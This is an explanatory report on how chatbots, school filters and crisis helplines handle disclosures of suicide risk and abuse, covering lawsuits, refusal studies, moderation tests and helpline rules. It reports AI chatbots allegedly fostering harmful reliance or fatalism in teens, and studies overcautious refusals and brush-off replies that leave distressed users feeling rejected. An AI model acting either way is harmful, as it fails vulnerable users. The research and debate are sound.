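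The courts have not settled who is right. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raine case to 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The order also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to manage them together. The cases are now centralised in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the other families. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Eight US states filed their own suits in October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

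One newer case suggests how much a self-harm classifier could miss. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October that it was suing over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and he counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a term from Greek philosophy for a life well lived, in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). This too is an allegation, and there may have been plainer warnings in other chats. But if much of the conversation was about Greek ethics, a program that scores one message at a time would have flagged little of it.

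### A woman who told only ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg was 29, so her case is evidence about an adult. She had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington, and by late 2024 she was looking for a job, sleeping badly and telling her parents that she felt anxious and depressed. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says that Sophie had not told her parents or her best friend how bad things were, and that Sophie's therapist did not know she was suicidal.

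Sophie had told her agony to ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, a friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations. The family shared them with NPR. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) is a news report rather than a court allegation, and her parents decided not to sue.

ChatGPT did recommend 988, the US suicide and crisis line, but nobody knows whether Sophie contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Giving someone a phone number in a chat leaves them to make that connection themselves, though they are the person least able to do it.

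Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to anyone else. She may be right. Unlike many of the young people in the surveys, Sophie had a therapist, a close friend and parents who already knew she was struggling, and a chatbot that was always available may have made it easier to keep the worst from all of them. But Sophie might have hidden it anyway. People concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and one case can't show what she would have done without ChatGPT.

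The same uncertainty applies to blocking. If ChatGPT had ended the conversation the first time Sophie mentioned suicide, she might have told her friend, or nobody. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) describes an opinion article in which Reiley asked whether chatbots should have to report conversations about self-harm. A report would have brought in a person, which neither a block nor a phone number does. But someone who hides her suicidal thoughts from a therapist might also hide them from a chatbot that she knows will report them.

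A modest practical lesson for parents and schools is that a teenager who is already seeing a counsellor may still be telling a chatbot things the counsellor doesn't know, so it is worth the counsellor asking.

### School filters block a suicide prevention site

The clearest records of software blocking help concern websites rather than chatbots. The Children's Internet Protection Act, a US federal law passed in 2000, requires schools that want subsidised internet access to keep pupils from seeing obscene or harmful images. Nearly all school districts therefore buy web filters, which sort sites into categories, and each district chooses which categories to block. *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a 2024 investigation by the US news organisation The Markup, found that districts blocked far more than the law required, including text.

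In Rockwood, a school district near St. Louis, the filter blocked the website of The Trevor Project, a charity that offers suicide prevention help to LGBTQ+ young people. The site fell into a category called "human sexuality", although it contains no pornography. Grace Steldt, a pupil there, remembered an eighth-grade teacher putting up a poster about the charity to show that help was available, but the filter would have stopped her from opening the site on the school network. The district had unblocked it for high school students after individual requests but left it blocked for younger ones. District records listed some failed attempts to visit such sites.

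Cameron Samuels ran into the same block in the Katy school district in Texas after starting ninth grade in 2018, but did not challenge the whole category until the final year of school. District administrators rejected the complaint, but the school board overruled them and unblocked the category for high school students. When a mother later asked for The Trevor Project to be unblocked in Katy's elementary schools, the board refused. An appeal process like this is useless to a pupil who needs help tonight, though it may be good enough for one who needs a website for an essay. Only three of the 16 districts whose records The Markup obtained let pupils ask directly for a site to be unblocked.

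These findings are limited. The Markup asked 26 districts for records, and 16 supplied them. It chose many of the 26 because they had banned the most library books, so they aren't typical of the country. The evidence of blocks on The Trevor Project comes from two districts. Katy refused to provide records, so the evidence there comes from Samuels and a screenshot. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* explains that the records also don't identify who tried to open a page. A failed visit to a suicide prevention site could have come from a child in danger, a child with a school project or a visiting adult. No record shows what happened to that person afterwards.

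The following year, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, surveyed teachers, parents and high school students nationwide about school technology. The results suggest that broad blocking was common. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* reports that nearly a third of the teachers said their schools blocked content related to LGBTQ+ people, and about 70% of both teachers and students said filters got in the way of assignments. In the group's 2023 survey, 57% of teachers had said filters made assignments harder for students. These results don't measure how often filters block suicide prevention sites.

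The law helps explain why districts block so much. The government can refuse subsidies to a district that filters too little, but the law sets no penalty for filtering too much. Rockwood's chief information officer said his department asks whether a site has an educational purpose before unblocking it, and a crisis service may well fail that test. But districts have a choice. Seattle's filter had a similar category for sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites, and the district left it unblocked.

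This matters for chatbots because many of them respond to a disclosure by giving the child a link. The homework company might show the 13-year-old who writes on Saturday night a kind notice with a helpline's web address. But if her school's filter also runs on the device at home and puts that helpline in a blocked category, she will be blocked again when she taps the link. A school can check for this in a few minutes by opening every link in the notice from pupils' accounts, including one for the youngest pupils.

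### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to under-18s

Character.AI runs a companion chatbot service where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son became emotionally attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In a memorandum later filed with the Superior Court of California, her lawyers described the case as the first wrongful death suit in the country against an AI company.

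A year after that lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit further. It offered them other activities with the characters, such as making videos and stories, and in November it launched interactive fiction in which users pick characters and make choices as the plot develops.

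This block applied to users because of their age, regardless of what they had written. The company announced it with a reason and almost four weeks' notice. It removed a real danger for a teenager whose character had been encouraging her to hurt herself. But another teenager, who had been telling a character every night about violence at home, lost the one place where she talked about it, and an interactive story gives her much less room to bring it up.

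Character.AI's announcement is evidence of what the company changed, but not of how many users were in either position or where they went next. Some probably moved to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which still allowed teenagers to chat freely. A company planning a similar closure could use the notice period to ask its young users who else they can talk to, and put those who have nobody in touch with a person before the chat ends.

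## What does a refusal do to someone in distress?

Adults in distress who turn to a chatbot and are refused often describe feeling ashamed, angry or rejected. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and small surveys. It shows how people felt at the time, but nobody has followed them to find out whether they came to harm. There is almost no direct evidence about children, so the best substitute is research on what children do after they tell a person about abuse and get a poor response.

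### Early accounts of rejection

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60 who used chatbots for their mental health. Most used Pi, Inflection's chatbot. They were generally happy with it, and some described the effect as life-changing. But for most of them, safety messages, such as scripted warnings or advice to see a professional, had interrupted the support.

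Li, an 18-year-old in the UK, said that being rejected after showing strong emotion felt as if you had "lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, who was 24, had already called a crisis line, which hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional, and she had to argue with it to get any comfort. A 25-year-old American began avoiding certain subjects after the system flagged one of his messages. Such avoidance could make a classifier less useful over time. A child who learns that the word "suicide" ends the conversation may write "tired" next time, which gives the program less to detect.

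None of the 19 people interviewed mentioned the harmful behaviour that had worried researchers about early chatbots. The closest thing to harm they reported was being rejected by a safety message when they were vulnerable. However, they had volunteered for the study, most had milder problems, and the group was too small to reveal rare disasters. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, a year later, describes the kind of danger that such a sample would miss. The interviews are good evidence that refusals can hurt, but they can't show that refusals do more damage than dangerous replies.

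People in more serious trouble report similar frustrations. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About 79% were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% afterwards took a recognised positive step, such as trying a coping exercise, contacting a professional or talking to someone they knew. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person went to sleep after growing frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

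"Crisis" had a broad meaning in this survey, including grief and arguments with a partner. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts, so the absence of helpline calls is weak evidence of what people in immediate danger do.

### The five phases of a refusal

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of refusals themselves. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 32 people who had used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all adults in the United States. Thirteen of the users had received a refusal while looking for support. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined outright or continued the conversation but steered the user to another subject.

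In the survey, professionals and users rated refusals in written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64. This 0.43-point gap is weak evidence that the groups disagree, because the standard deviation within each group was at least 1.7. The groups also rated different scenarios, since users saw ones that matched their own use of chatbots and professionals saw a random selection.

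Participants rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effects at 4.07. They expected a refusal to hurt at first and then do little lasting harm or good. But they were guessing how a refusal would affect someone in a scenario, and the researchers had based the scenarios on news reports and social media posts, most of which described bad experiences.

The interviews are more informative. Tang and colleagues conclude from them that a refusal has five phases and begins before the user sees it. They also collected suggestions for each phase.

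Before a chatbot refused them, users had come to think of it as a friend or a source of expert advice because of news articles, other people's stories or their own good experiences. One man regarded it as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him in an online conflict. Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits before anyone confides in them. One professional compared this to the label on a medicine, and another to therapists' warning that they must act if a client seems likely to attempt suicide. A homework tool could explain its limits on its opening screen, so that a pupil learns what it can't discuss before she confides in it.

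A man over 65 told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He stopped feeling that it was on his side and began to worry about what would happen to his information. Participants suggested that a chatbot should ask what a person means before refusing. It could also grade the risk as clinicians do, by asking whether someone has a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts. Following this advice would require a language model rather than a hard filter.

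One woman said that outright refusals made her feel ashamed. Yet she preferred them to gentle changes of subject, because she could tell that something she had written had set off the system. Users wanted refusals to blame the software's limits, not the person. The same woman also proposed a "listening mode", in which people could keep writing after the chatbot's usual replies had stopped. This could mislead a child, who might believe that someone was reading what she wrote.

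Many refusals end with a referral. A man who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre was angry when ChatGPT sent him for help, but later came to think it had been right. Another user avoided the 988 crisis line because she worried about her privacy and that police might turn up. A disabled user felt insulted by advice to take a walk outside. Participants suggested local services. One therapist would ask which of two crisis services the person was more likely to use, because making a choice reminds people that they have some control.

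*Finally, people deal with having been refused.* Some accepted the refusal once they had calmed down. One woman moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which suggests a risk that a pupil refused by her homework tool may go to a chatbot that no adult at the school can see. A professional pointed out that therapists sometimes upset clients by reporting a suicide risk but can repair the relationship later, which a chatbot probably can't do. Participants proposed that the chatbot check later whether the user had contacted anyone, or arrange for a person to call.

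These interviews are mostly about refusals that users recognised, so they offer little evidence about silent blocks. But while searching for cases online, Tang and colleagues noticed that people who did not realise a refusal was deliberate often wrote that the chatbot had "stopped working". This supports the suspicion that users will mistake a silent block for a fault.

### A theory of harm and an untested remedy

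Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that occurs when a safety system suddenly ends an emotional conversation. The harm is secondary because the protective measure causes it, as a medical treatment can cause an injury.

Ni and Yang argue that when a person confides in a chatbot, its warm replies create a sense of safety and perhaps something like attachment. In their account, the safety system then cuts in, often when the person most needs support, and the sudden change feels like rejection. It may leave the person ashamed or more distressed, and less willing to seek help from either software or people. Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers, and on the ethics of therapy, which treat ending treatment without any transition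 as abandonment.

The evidence for this chain is limited. Ni and Yang present one anonymous post from the Chinese social network RedNote and take much of their description of how refusals feel from the 2024 interviews by Siddals and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support. The interviews by Tang and colleagues are separate evidence for the middle of the chain, because several users felt they had lost a supportive relationship. Neither set of interviews shows that refusals commonly stop people from seeking help later, and some of the users eventually accepted the chatbot's advice.

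If the theory is right, a refusal should hurt most when the chatbot was warm beforehand. A teenager who has talked to a companion chatbot every night would be at greater risk than the 13-year-old whose homework tool has only helped her with fractions. The 13-year-old could still be hurt, but probably because she told the tool about her distress and got no answer.

Ni and Yang propose a "compassionate completion standard" to replace the sudden stop. It has three main parts:

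- Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it has safety rules and what will happen if the conversation reaches a sensitive subject.
- When it detects a risk, it keeps the conversation open but slows it down. It acknowledges the person's feelings, explains in plain language which rule applies, and offers two to four safe choices, such as a calming exercise, drafting a message to someone trusted or planning a call to a helpline.
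- It then says that the limit comes from its design and is not the person's fault, helps to plan the next step, checks that the plan suits them and explains how they can return.

Ni and Yang call part of the last stage a "warm handoff", but no human joins the conversation. The chatbot only helps the user prepare to contact someone, so this step is a detailed referral.

Nobody has tested the standard, and Ni and Yang present it as a hypothesis. They want randomised trials to check, among other things, whether the extra steps prolong dangerous conversations. That is a serious concern because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a chat gets longer. One of Ni and Yang's sample replies invites the user to come back and "keep building on what's working", which could encourage a lonely teenager to rely on the chatbot. Ni founded a company that works on human-AI interaction, though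 the paper doesn't promote a product.

A homework company can use the safest parts of the theory without accepting all of it. A prewritten notice like the one a developer can show after an Azure error already covers most of them. In the notice, the company could also acknowledge that the message sounds serious and offer a second way to reach a person. This carries little risk even if abrupt refusals do less harm than Ni and Yang expect.

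### Sympathetic replies that close the conversation

A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested this with OLMo-2-32b, an open language model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They chose seven known risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-injury. They wrote messages for five fictional clients, each of whom revealed the factors one at a time in a different order.

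The researchers recruited 43 US therapists and trainees, who sent the messages to the model in their own words. They rated 829 replies to their own messages, recording whether each reply did each of five things: name the risk, show empathy, encourage the person to seek support, give a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invite the person to keep talking about the problem.

Nearly all the replies showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource and 14% invited the client to continue. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. Meanwhile, the model became more likely to name the risk. A typical late reply might therefore name the risk, express sympathy and recommend help without inviting the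 client to continue.

Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard because a person could take it as dismissal. They cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't put the idea in someone's head and may reduce suicidal thoughts. But that research concerns conversations with people, and clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot should invite more discussion. Writers for UMass Chan Medical School wanted a hard stop in worrying conversations. By their standard, fewer invitations might be an improvement if the chatbot also put the person in touch with someone.

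It is also unclear why the model issued fewer invitations as the conversation went on, because each new message added one risk factor. The client may have seemed to be in more danger, or the model may issue fewer invitations in any long chat. A comparison with seven harmless messages would have helped to separate the two explanations. The study also covers only one model from early 2025, and its clients were imaginary. ChatGPT had almost the opposite fault in its conversations with Adam Raine, since it kept encouraging him to confide in it.

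### What moderation systems flag in counselling

How often these interruptions happen depends partly on the classifiers. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety systems would treat normal counselling as unacceptable. They used transcripts of 258 counselling conversations, 154 of which earlier researchers had rated as good counselling and 104 as poor. Two team members marked harmful content using OpenAI's categories, which include self-harm, sexual content and violence. The team then ran every transcript five times through each of three moderation systems and used the majority result.

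| System | Share flagged as unsafe | Harmful material caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 1% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 28% | 34% | 0.51 |

All three systems did little better than guessing, which would score about 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of a system's success rates on harmful and harmless material. The main problem was missed harm, although the researchers had initially worried that guardrails would stop therapeutic conversations. They also trained a small model for the task, but it caught only 51% of the harmful material.

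Llama Guard came closer to the expected problem. About 90% of its flags fell under "specialized advice", a category for medical, legal and financial guidance. Counsellors routinely give advice, so a developer who used Llama Guard to check a chatbot's replies could end up blocking useful ones.

These results suggest that someone talking about everyday problems will not often trigger OpenAI's or Google's system. They are less reassuring about a child who mentions suicide or sexual abuse, because Kim and colleagues give no count of transcripts on those subjects. The paper also leaves unclear what the systems missed, because it describes their target first as sensitive content in the conversation and later as toxic replies by therapists. The study included no users and did not test Microsoft's filter, which most of the developers' complaints were about.

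### When a child tells someone and gets a poor response

Children who tell a person about abuse often have to do it more than once. Allnock and Miller (2013), in *No one noticed, no one heard*, interviewed 60 people aged 18 to 24 who had suffered high levels of abuse in childhood, and over 80% had tried to tell someone. They had made 203 disclosures in total, and the people they told acted on 117, according to EduCare's *New report from the NSPCC* (2013). Those who had been sexually abused took an average of seven years to tell someone successfully and get help, according to The Independent's *Children who report abuse are often ignored, says NSPCC*. *How children and young people disclose*, a study of 51 adult survivors of child sexual abuse, found that most had told many times before anybody acted, and some never got a response.

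One bad response therefore doesn't always silence a child for good. But both studies relied on adults who were willing to describe their abuse to a researcher. Someone who told once, wasn't believed and never mentioned it again is less likely to volunteer, so the interviews probably make children look more persistent than they are.

Allnock and Kiff (2023), in *Listening to children and young people's experiences of disclosing child sexual abuse*, found that insensitive or ineffective responses can affect whether young people seek help again. *Unveiling Child Sexual Abuse Disclosure in China* examined survivors' online posts. Of the 38 survivors who had told relatives or friends, 26 met a negative reaction, meaning scolding, disbelief or no response. The researchers concluded that such reactions hindered further disclosure, though the posts can't show how many of the children would otherwise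 have told more people.

*Differences Between Girls and Boys in the Disclosure of Sexual Violence* draws on a 2013 survey of children in Finland, in which 126 described how people reacted when they disclosed sexual violence. Just over half received comfort and support, while a quarter met disbelief, anger, a lack of support or advice to keep quiet. The survey also asked 40 children why they had told nobody, and 23 did not believe that telling would help. A child who asks for help and gets an error message could come to believe the same.

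According to *Recanting Children's Descriptions of Influences and Pressures to Recant*, children are more likely to take back a report of abuse when the suspected abuser is a parent figure and when their mother or other relatives don't support them. A young woman in the NSPCC research had told a teacher that her father was abusing her. Police and social workers then questioned her with both parents in the room, and she denied it because she could see her father in the corner. Retractions like hers come from a child's dependence on her family. A blocked message doesn't create that pressure to retract, though an alert that reaches the wrong adult could.

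### How far this applies to software

For the girl, a blocked message is more like getting no answer than being called a liar or hearing someone take her stepfather's side. She may also care much less about a homework tool's reaction than about her mother's. She might shrug off an error and tell a friend the next day. A block might even lead some children to talk to a person sooner than a sympathetic chatbot would.

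Research on disclosure also gives reasons to expect harm from a refusal. CSA Centre's *Key messages from research on identifying and responding to disclosures* (2019) describes disclosure as a process that can take a long time and is influenced by other people's reactions. Children weigh the risks of telling and may reveal a little at first. University of Bedfordshire's *Disclosing child sexual abuse* reports that children usually tell a friend or their mother first, and that fewer than 15% of first disclosures go to teachers, health workers, the authorities or others with a duty to report. A child who tells a chatbot about abuse may be practising for one of those conversations, and may put it off if the chatbot returns an error.

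A pupil who writes to a tool on her school account may assume that the school can see her message, particularly if teachers have warned that they monitor devices. If nobody mentions the message, she may conclude that the school knows and has decided to do nothing, even though a teacher who heard the same words would have to pass them on. The disclosure research probably applies quite well here, because she believes that people have ignored her.

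The notice on her screen could prevent that misunderstanding. If no human will see her message, the notice should say so plainly and give her a way to reach someone who will answer.

### Why many clinicians still prefer a referral

The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed understood why a refusal can hurt. One warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that a chatbot that only gave a crisis number could seem to be "hanging up on them". The interviewees still generally supported sending people to human help.

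The professionals start from the medical principle of doing no harm. Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will write or how a person in crisis will take it, and a chatbot can't observe someone as a clinician in the same room can. A referral might feel like abandonment, but a longer reply could also go wrong, perhaps more dangerously. One professional saw referring the person to a human as the only reliable way to make a chatbot's crisis reply ethical.

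This is a reasonable argument for limiting what a chatbot says about suicide, especially to children. It is a less convincing argument for offering only a phone number, since none of the 53 adults surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues reported calling a helpline. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how long chatbots keep recommending help after a user says no. The professionals' argument also doesn't support silent blocks, which withhold the referral they considered essential.

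Some of them thought a middle course was possible. One thought AI could be a first point of contact that directs people to the right help, and others wanted it to acknowledge a person's feelings before redirecting them. The 16 mental health experts interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues likewise considered contact with other people essential in a crisis. They suggested smaller steps for someone who isn't ready to call a stranger, such as naming a person who might be supportive or practising what to say.

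### What researchers have yet to measure

Children are largely missing from the research on refusals. Tang and colleagues studied only adults. Ajmani and colleagues left out under-18s for ethical reasons but interviewed people who work with young people. Siddals and colleagues included two 17-year-olds, but their published comments aren't about refusals. A younger child may find a refusal more confusing than an adult does, or forget it sooner.

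The samples are also small and consist of people who chose to talk about their experiences. No study has compared people who met a refusal with similar people who didn't, then checked weeks later whether they had told anyone, sought care or hurt themselves. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell how much harm refusals cause or whether kinder wording reduces it.

Researchers would struggle to justify giving some suicidal children an error message to see what happened. They could instead compare two notices that both offer help, and count how many children contact a service through each. They could also use the method Allnock and Miller used to study abuse, and ask people aged 18 to 24 what they told chatbots as children, what response they got and whom they told next.

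## What do crisis lines do when a caller is at risk?

The clinicians who prefer a referral assume that someone trained will answer. On a crisis line, that person is a volunteer or paid counsellor who follows written rules about what to ask, when to involve someone else and when to act without the caller's consent.

The fullest published rules come from the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that answer calls, texts and chats across the United States. Crisis Text Line is a separate US text service. Children in the UK can contact Childline, a free 24-hour service run by the NSPCC, and those in Canada can contact Kids Help Phone. According to Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends*, suicide was the subject under-18s discussed most with its volunteers in 2025, and a third of conversations with boys under 14 mentioned it.

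### From the first message to a safety plan

A person who texts a crisis line usually gets an automated greeting, then waits for a human. At Crisis Text Line, a program scores people's messages for suicide risk and moves those with high scores up the queue. Crisis Text Line (2020) reported that texters at high risk waited an average of 25 seconds.

Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes an early version of this program, which learned from conversations that counsellors had labelled as about suicide. It used only a texter's opening messages and identified 86% of people at severe, imminent risk. Many words were stronger signs of danger than "suicide".

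This program is a classifier, like the one in a homework tool's filter, and it also makes mistakes. But a high score gets the texter to a person sooner, while a filter would have stopped her message. A miss also does less damage, because the 14% of high-risk texters whom the program overlooked kept their place in the queue, and the counsellors who answered would ask them about suicide anyway.

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever the person called about. A guide to the policy, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, sets out two questions that counsellors can put in their own words: whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors should ask within about five minutes of a call starting,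 or within five to seven messages of a chat, because someone who has already harmed themselves may need an ambulance first. Asking about the past few days also lets people who aren't ready to talk about today start with an earlier day.

If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses four things: the desire to die, the intent to act, the capability to do it, and "buffers" that protect the person, such as a friend who is with them. Crisis Text Line's counsellors similarly ask about suicidal thoughts, then a plan, then access to the means, and finally whether the person expects to act within 24 to 48 hours. About 20% of conversations involve some suicidal thoughts and 3% meet all four of these conditions, according to Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023).

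At 988, a person is at "imminent risk" if the counsellor believes they will probably kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, acknowledges that two counsellors may judge the same caller differently and that suicide risk can change from minute to minute. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 network.

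For most people with suicidal thoughts, the next step is a safety plan. The counsellor and the caller work out together the warning signs, what helps the caller cope or distracts them, which friends and professionals they could contact, and how to make their surroundings safer. Ideally, the caller gets a written copy. Childline's *Our confidentiality promise* describes a similar conversation, where a counsellor may ask how the child can stay safe right now and whether anyone nearby can support them.

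A counsellor could ask the 13-year-old who wrote on Saturday night who else is in the house before suggesting whom she should tell. A standard plan with a line for "parent or carer" would not include that step.

### Warm and cold transfers

Some callers need help the counsellor can't give, such as an ambulance or a therapist who already knows them. The counsellor can connect them to that help through a cold transfer or a warm transfer, which is the helpline term for a warm handoff.

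| | Cold transfer | Warm transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Who stays on the line | Nobody. The first helper gives a number or connects the call, then leaves | The first helper, until the next one has taken over |
| What the next helper knows | Nothing, so the caller has to start again | The risk, what has happened so far, and where the caller is |
| What happens if nobody answers | The caller is alone, and the first helper never finds out | The first helper is still there and tries someone else |

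In its guide, the 988 Lifeline describes most parts of a warm transfer without using that term. If a friend rings about someone who is suicidal, the counsellor can set up a three-way call with the person at risk or, sometimes, that person's therapist. If an ambulance is on its way, the counsellor can stay on the line until they know the crew has arrived. If the centre sends a mobile crisis team of mental health workers to the person, the counsellor can tell the team everything the centre has learned.

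Under the policy, 988 centres must check that help arrived after requesting emergency services. If it didn't, the guide suggests that the counsellor contact the person again, ask a friend or relative to look in on them, alert their therapist, or ask the police to keep checking. Emergency services sometimes refuse to confirm whether help arrived, in which case the centre must record how it tried to find out.

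Distance makes this harder for a national service. A Kids Help Phone representative told Canada's parliament that a counsellor might be in Toronto while the person in crisis is in Sioux Lookout, a small town in northern Ontario (transcript on openparliament.ca). A 911 call from Toronto wouldn't easily reach the right police station, so the service first contacts the RCMP, Canada's national police force, which connects it to local officers.

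### When a helpline tells someone else

A child's first worry about calling may be who else will find out. The answer depends on which service she calls.

Childline keeps most conversations confidential, but it may tell someone if:

- the child asks it to, or a court or the law requires it
- it believes that the child's life or someone else's is in danger
- the person hurting her holds a position of trust and could hurt other children, as a teacher, sports coach or doctor could
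- she is seriously hurting someone else
- another child is being hurt and cannot tell anyone or understand what is happening.

NSPCC's *Childline*, a page for professionals, adds children who are too young, or otherwise unable, to make a sensible decision about their own safety.

Abuse by a parent is not on the list by itself. Childline gives the example of a child whose father is sexually abusing her and who thinks he is also abusing her three-year-old sister. Childline might have to pass this on because of the sister. So the 13-year-old could tell Childline that an adult at home hurts her and, if nobody's life was in danger, decide for herself whether anyone else should know. A teacher who heard the same thing would have to report it. Her statement that she doesn't want to be alive could change the outcome, depending on what the counsellor learned by asking about it.

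Childline says it works this way so that young people can choose when to tell and keep control of their situation. This means some abuse continues while a child decides. If Childline does have to tell someone, it tries to discuss with her first who that should be. If it can't, it messages her Childline account straight afterwards or the next day. It also contacts the police, ambulance service or social workers it told, to find out what they did.

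Samaritans, which takes calls from people of all ages in the UK and Ireland, gives adults much more freedom. It respects an adult's decision to end their own life and will keep talking to someone who has already acted on that decision. It calls an ambulance if the caller asks for one and can't do it themselves, or if a caller who has given their location then becomes incoherent or unconscious. Samaritans believes the decision belongs to the caller, and in *Contact a Samaritan* it tells callers that they are the experts on their own lives.

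Samaritans doesn't rely on a child's judgement as it does on an adult's, because a child may be unable to make such decisions. *Learn about our Safeguarding Policy* (Watts, 2023) puts a child's welfare before everything else. If Samaritans can identify a child who is suffering abuse, it may contact other services after talking to the caller. On paper, Samaritans has a lower threshold than Childline for reporting a child's abuse at home, even though it leaves the most to an adult's judgement.

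Canada's rule is stricter still. According to Kids Help Phone's *Privacy and Confidentiality Policy*, its staff and volunteers have a legal duty to report if a young person says someone has hurt her, is hurting her or is likely to hurt her. They must also report if she plans to hurt herself and they cannot keep her safe. They promise to explain the duty and involve her as far as possible.

All these rules depend on knowing who the child is. A Samaritans volunteer can't see a caller's number. Childline can see a child's phone number if she calls, or her internet address if she goes online, but nothing else unless she tells them. Kids Help Phone's *Texting FAQs* explains that texting is confidential but not anonymous, because a supervisor can look up a texter's details in an emergency, and it advises anyone worried about this to phone instead. A child can therefore try out a disclosure before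 she gives her name, but not on a homework tool she has logged into with her school account.

### Sending emergency services

Helplines often use the term "active rescue" for sending police or an ambulance to a caller, especially without the caller's consent. The 988 Lifeline dropped the term when it revised its policy in December 2022. A former crisis line director told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new policy was not very different in practice.

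The 988 Lifeline's current policy (2024) tells counsellors to try the least invasive option first. As a last resort, they must send help without consent, but only when someone at imminent risk won't or can't do anything to stay safe, or when a suicide attempt has already begun. The Lifeline justifies this by its main purpose, preventing suicide among the people who use it. A supervisor must be available for advice whenever a centre is open, and must review each case in which the centre called emergency services, ideally within 72 hours.

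At Crisis Text Line, a supervisor decides whether to contact emergency services and uses the texter's phone number and carrier to find the local 911 centre. The counsellor keeps texting with the person in the meantime.

988 centres rarely send emergency services. Drapeau collected reports from these centres, and from the same network under its earlier name, for the financial years 2020 to 2023. The centres sent emergency services in 38,759 of about 1.97 million calls, or 2.0%. The caller had agreed in 16,779 of these cases and had not agreed in 16,402 (about 0.8% of all calls). In the rest, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether the caller had agreed.

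Text services report similar rates of emergency intervention. Crisis Text Line's rate was 0.82% of conversations in 2020. Its 2023 report implies a rate of about 0.9%, since 3% of conversations involved imminent risk and counsellors calmed 69% of those without outside help. In Ireland, spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026) covers five years of Text About It, a text line for young people that adults can also use. The line's staff arranged 2,922 emergency interventions, or about 1.2% of conversations, and made 1,303 reports to Tusla, the Irish child protection agency.

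Centres can differ widely in how often they send emergency services. In a 2007 sample of four centres in the US network, one sent them in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. The callers probably didn't differ enough to explain that gap, so a caller's chance of a visit from the police seems to have depended partly on which centre answered.

Helplines have also done too little. In a study from 2003 and 2004 that Drapeau reviews, researchers listened in on calls to US crisis centres and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors sent help in six of these calls, and in three they stayed on the line until it arrived. Eight callers changed their minds during the call. These findings led the network to write its first guidelines on imminent risk.

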